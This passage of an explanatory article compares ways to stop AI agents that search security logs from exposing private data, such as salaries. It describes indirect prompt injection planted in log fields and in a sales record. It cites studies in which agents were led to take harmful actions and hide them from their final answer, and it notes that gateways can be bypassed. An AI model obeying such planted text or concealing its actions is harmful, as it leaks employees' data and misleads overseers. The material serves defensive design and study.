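payroll   "Updated pay for M. Lopez from 71,000 to 78,500"
```

The agent needs only the logon and device records. But the payroll application also writes a line whenever somebody's pay changes, and a search for "lopez" would return that line too. The company could prevent this in its pipeline or gateway, in the catalogue of its data platform, or in the identity system that manages employees' accounts.

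### Removing the salary before storage

A pipeline can remove or disguise the sensitive values in a record before anyone stores it. Datadog's *Redact Sensitive Data From Your Logs On-Prem by Using Observability Pipelines* describes rules that look for text in a known format, such as a card number. The pipeline can then remove the number, keep only its last four digits, or replace it with a hash, which is a code computed from the number. The same number always produces the same hash, so an agent can tell that two records concern one card without seeing the number. Cribl also offers encryption, which lets authorized staff recover the original value.

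Salaries are harder to protect this way than card numbers, which have a recognizable format. The number 78,500 could be a salary, a file size or a number of milliseconds. Hashing salaries would not help much either, unless the calculation also used a secret key. There are only a million whole-dollar salaries below $1 million, so anyone who knew how the pipeline computed the hash could try them all.

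Atlan's *How to Handle PII and Sensitive Data in AI Pipelines* lists free text and renamed fields among the things that pattern matching misses. Atlan sells a competing approach, but it fairly points out that masking fails when an unmasked copy travels by another path. A company that keeps all its raw records has such a copy. DataBahn's federated search also covers storage outside the pipeline, so it may return records that never went through the pipeline's redaction.

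Redaction works best for data that nobody should have logged, such as a password an application recorded by mistake. But the payroll department may need the pay change to trace a wrong payment, so redacting it for everyone would be a poor solution.

### What a gateway can see

DataBahn's MCP Hub controls requests when an agent makes them. DataBahn says it gives agents "the same access your analysts have", which may be too much. If security analysts can search the whole data lake, the agent can too. An analyst looking for a laptop would probably ignore a pay change in the results, but an agent might copy it into an incident report.

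A gateway can be stricter than that. Docker sells one that authenticates the user, limits which servers and tools that person can reach, and applies a policy to each call. The company could let the agent look up a device by its address but not run general searches of the lake. A gateway can also catch a harmful combination of requests. Traefik, another gateway vendor, gives the example of an agent that reads customer data from several systems and then posts it to an outside address. Each system receives only one request, which looks legitimate, but the whole sequence passes through the gateway.

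A gateway has much less information about the data itself. Nothing in a search for "lopez" shows that one of the results will contain a salary. The gateway would have to inspect the results, and it would then have the same trouble as the pipeline in recognizing that 78,500 is a salary.

Agents can also bypass the gateway. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Agents* promises an extensive audit trail, but only when all traffic goes through the product. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* warns about unapproved MCP servers that developers run on their own machines. A company can reduce this risk by configuring its data stores to accept agent connections only from the gateway.

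### What a catalogue can see

Databricks' Unity Catalog enforces permissions in the data store. Databricks' *Row filters and column masks* explains how a filter hides whole rows and a mask hides or changes the values in a column, depending on who is asking. The company could hide payroll rows from everyone outside the payroll department. An agent using the engineer's permissions would get the logon and device records but no salaries, regardless of how it worded its search or which gateway it used.

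This is the most precise control, but it covers only the data in the catalogue. In the November investigation, the agent also searched a SIEM and an archive of raw firewall logs, where Databricks' filters would not apply. A program with its own key to the cloud storage that holds the tables' files could also read those files directly.

An example in Databricks' manual shows how easily a filter can expose data it should hide. A table lists four employees, and the filter should show only those with no department. The filter declares the department as a whole number, but the column contains text. Databricks cannot convert "exec" or "engineering" to a number and, with strict checking turned off, treats both as blank. The query then returns all four salaries without an error.

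Some other mistakes are safer. If two different filters apply to the same person and table, Databricks blocks access and returns an error.

Databricks also sells a gateway that uses the catalogue's permissions. According to Databricks' *AI governance guide*, its service policies, which are still in beta, can block a request because of its content or hold it until a person approves. Bain & Company argues for putting such controls close to the data because every copy elsewhere needs its own permissions. That is a good reason not to buy MCP Hub if most of a company's logs are in Databricks, but a weaker one for a company with twelve SIEMs.

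### Whose permissions the agent uses

A company's identity system records who its employees are, which groups they belong to and whether they still work there. Snowflake's guide describes a June 2026 extension to MCP that uses this system to control which MCP servers each person can use. An engineer signs in once, and the company can withdraw all that access when the engineer leaves. But this control applies to whole servers, so it could keep the agent out of the data lake but couldn't let it read device records there while hiding salaries.

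The identity system is more useful for supplying the other controls with the identity of whoever the agent is working for. Many agents connect through a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. Traefik points out that the agent then inherits all of the account's permissions. Enterprise DNA notes in an article on Databricks' gateway that such an agent's requests are also hard to trace back to anyone.

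The alternative, as with OpenAI's data agent, is for the agent to use the permissions of the person asking. This works for the engineer, who cannot read salaries. If a payroll manager asks the same question, however, the agent can read salaries because the manager can. A safer rule gives the agent only what both the person and the task allow:

```
ILLUSTRATION: combining two sets of permissions

payroll manager may read     logons, devices, payroll
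login investigation needs    logons, devices
agent may read               logons, devices
```

A test by Reco, a security vendor, shows the value of the extra limit. Reco planted an instruction in a sales record, and a sales agent running Anthropic's Fable model read it and looked up an unrelated company's deals. Inherited permissions would have allowed the query if the salesperson could see both companies, but a limit based on the task could have stopped it.

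Default settings matter as well. *Permit MCP Gateway*, the manual for another product, describes a system where no agent can use a tool until somebody grants permission. In Workato's *Enterprise Context MCP*, a new server starts with every connected data source enabled. Workato does this so that customers don't lose access they already had, but somebody then has to turn off any source that agents shouldn't use, such as payroll.

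| Control | What it can see | What it can block | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Records on their way to storage | Values that match a rule, for every reader | Raw copies and unconnected sources |
| Gateway | Requests, users and agents | Tools, servers and sequences of requests | Connections made without it |
| Catalogue | Tables, rows, columns and users | Particular rows and values | Data in other stores |
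| Identity system | People, groups and accounts | Sign-ins and access to whole servers | Shared accounts, and private data on a permitted server |

A company should probably start with permissions in the data stores, because they apply however the agent reaches the data. But many logs sit in archives that can't restrict access to individual rows, and a gateway may be the best control available there. These archives are the strongest reason for a company to buy MCP Hub.

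### What an audit record must contain

If the agent did put the salary in a report, the company would need to find out why. An audit record should let an investigator reconstruct what the agent was trying to do, what it read, which rules applied and what it did next:

```
ILLUSTRATION: one entry in an audit record

time            2026-11-24T10:42:07Z
person          dchen, security engineer
agent           login-investigator 12, with exact model version
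instructions    full text given to the model
request         "Which device did this failed logon come from?"
call            lake.search("lopez")
decision        allowed by policy 31, version 4
returned        2 records, with identifiers and exact contents
data history    parser 9; no redaction rule applied
next step       wrote incident report 2207
seal            code computed from this entry and the one before
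```

Permit's log records who made a request, what it was, where and when it happened, and whether the gateway allowed it. The log would show the search but not why the results contained a salary. The "data history" line, known as lineage, shows that no redaction rule had applied to the payroll record.

The Next Web reported that DataBahn can log how each piece of data was changed and routed. Because DataBahn sells both the pipeline and the gateway, it is well placed to connect this history to an agent's request, although the company did not say in its August announcement whether it does. Records from a graph such as Reef also need to show how each relationship was established. Salesforce, for example, labels relationships as observed by its software, inferred by it or verified by a person. If an agent blamed the wrong device owner, that label would show whether the software had only inferred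 who owned the device.

The exact contents matter because an agent's own explanation may be wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which participants tried to make agents take harmful actions and, in most scenarios, also had to keep any sign of this out of the agent's final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times.

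The company also has to trust the record. Traefik's *MCP Gateway* points out that the people who operate ordinary traces can alter them. The seal in the illustration would expose a later change if the company kept a copy of the latest code where those people couldn't edit it. A complete record would also contain the salary, so the company must protect the log as carefully as the payroll data. Databricks advises restricting access to the raw traces and making redacted copies.

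### Text that outsiders write

Even the records an agent is supposed to read can be dangerous. The record of a failed login may include whatever username the visitor typed, and a website's log includes text the visitor's browser sent. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that a provider that records this text faithfully, as it should, passes an attacker's words on to every program that reads the log. A language model receives both its instructions and the logs as text, so it may mistake part of a log for an instruction. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It could lead an agent to dismiss an attack as harmless or to use its permissions to fetch salary data.

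Some models are much easier to mislead than others. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models cloud logs containing planted commands, along with tools that appeared able to carry them out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. When Shah told the models to investigate without fixing anything, the rate was below 2% for every model except Llama, which still issued the commands 30% of the time.

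In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. The participants could see the agent's conversation in advance, which most real attackers cannot, but these rates also don't measure the chance of success over repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan found strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Attackers can easily repeat attempts through logs because they can make thousands of failed logins.

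Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test allowing 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but a model that failed in 2% of such scenarios would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 129.

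Extra safeguards can help too. Anthropic cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 8.0% to 1.4% with Opus 4.5. On a public benchmark, Meta's filters reduced the rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat. But a defense can look much stronger against familiar attacks than against an attacker who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. The researchers adapted their attacks and got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time.

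### Does cleaning data in the pipeline help?

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested some simple defenses on invented security logs. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to classify records, summarize them and recommend a response. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded:

| Defense | Classifying | Summarizing | Recommending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
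| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields, suspicious text removed | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields, answers limited to fixed choices | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

Removing suspicious text clearly helped with summaries but not with classification. The averages include kinds of planted text that almost always failed, while the kind that worked best against summaries still succeeded 27% of the time after cleaning.

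Shah found that Microsoft's filter caught only one of 32 planted texts in logs and Google's caught none, but both recognized the same texts outside the logs. A pipeline might do better because it has already separated the username from the rest of the record and could check it by itself. Shah did not test this, but DataBahn or a customer easily could.

Checking records with a language model is more thorough but slow. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) put a screening program between a SIEM and its model. Detection of planted text rose from 25% to 94.5%, and the program wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. The median time per request rose from 0.31 seconds to about 14 seconds on a single Apple computer. At that speed, checking 2,000 log lines one at a time would take almost eight hours. Using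 a smaller model to decide which requests needed the full check cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58%.

Koutidis and colleagues also tried simple rules that recognize disguised text without a model. Adding them to the full screen raised detection only to 95%, but they take very little computation. A sensible design would apply these rules to every record in the pipeline and save the slower check for records an agent is about to read.

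Cleaning can also destroy evidence, because the planted text may be the clearest sign of an attack. The pipeline should keep the original where agents can't read it and give them a cleaned version with a warning.

A company shouldn't count on catching every planted instruction, so it also has to limit what a misled agent can do. Koutidis and colleagues let their model choose only from a short list of actions, while ordinary software checks the details and writes the commands. The system in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) blocks outbound network access, so code written by a misled model can't send records to an outsider. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a more ambitious approach, Microsoft's FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent. A pipeline could support this kind of control by labeling the fields that outsiders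 can write to.

### What happens if the gateway fails

A single gateway makes access much easier to manage. With ten agents and 20 data stores, it could replace 200 connections with 30, and the company could withdraw an agent's access in one place.

But a fault in the gateway would affect every agent. A gateway that worked 99.9% of the time would be down for almost nine hours a year, possibly during an attack, so analysts need another way to reach their data. Docker's gateway also supplies the credentials for the systems behind it, so an attacker who took over a gateway like that might be able to open all of those systems. A mistaken rule in the gateway could also expose many data stores, rather than the one table in Databricks' example.

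The company can limit the harm by keeping each store's own permissions in force. Suppose the gateway and the store each wrongly allow one forbidden request in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, one forbidden request in 10,000 gets past both. But if the gateway opens every store with the same powerful account, requests from the engineer and the payroll manager look identical to the store. The store then can't block what the gateway wrongly allows, and the rate goes back to one in 100.

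DataBahn's announcement mentions permissions but does not specify whose identity MCP Hub presents to each data store. A customer should ask DataBahn this before buying the product, then put a fake salary in the data lake and have the engineer's agent try to find it. The customer should repeat the test whenever the access rules change.
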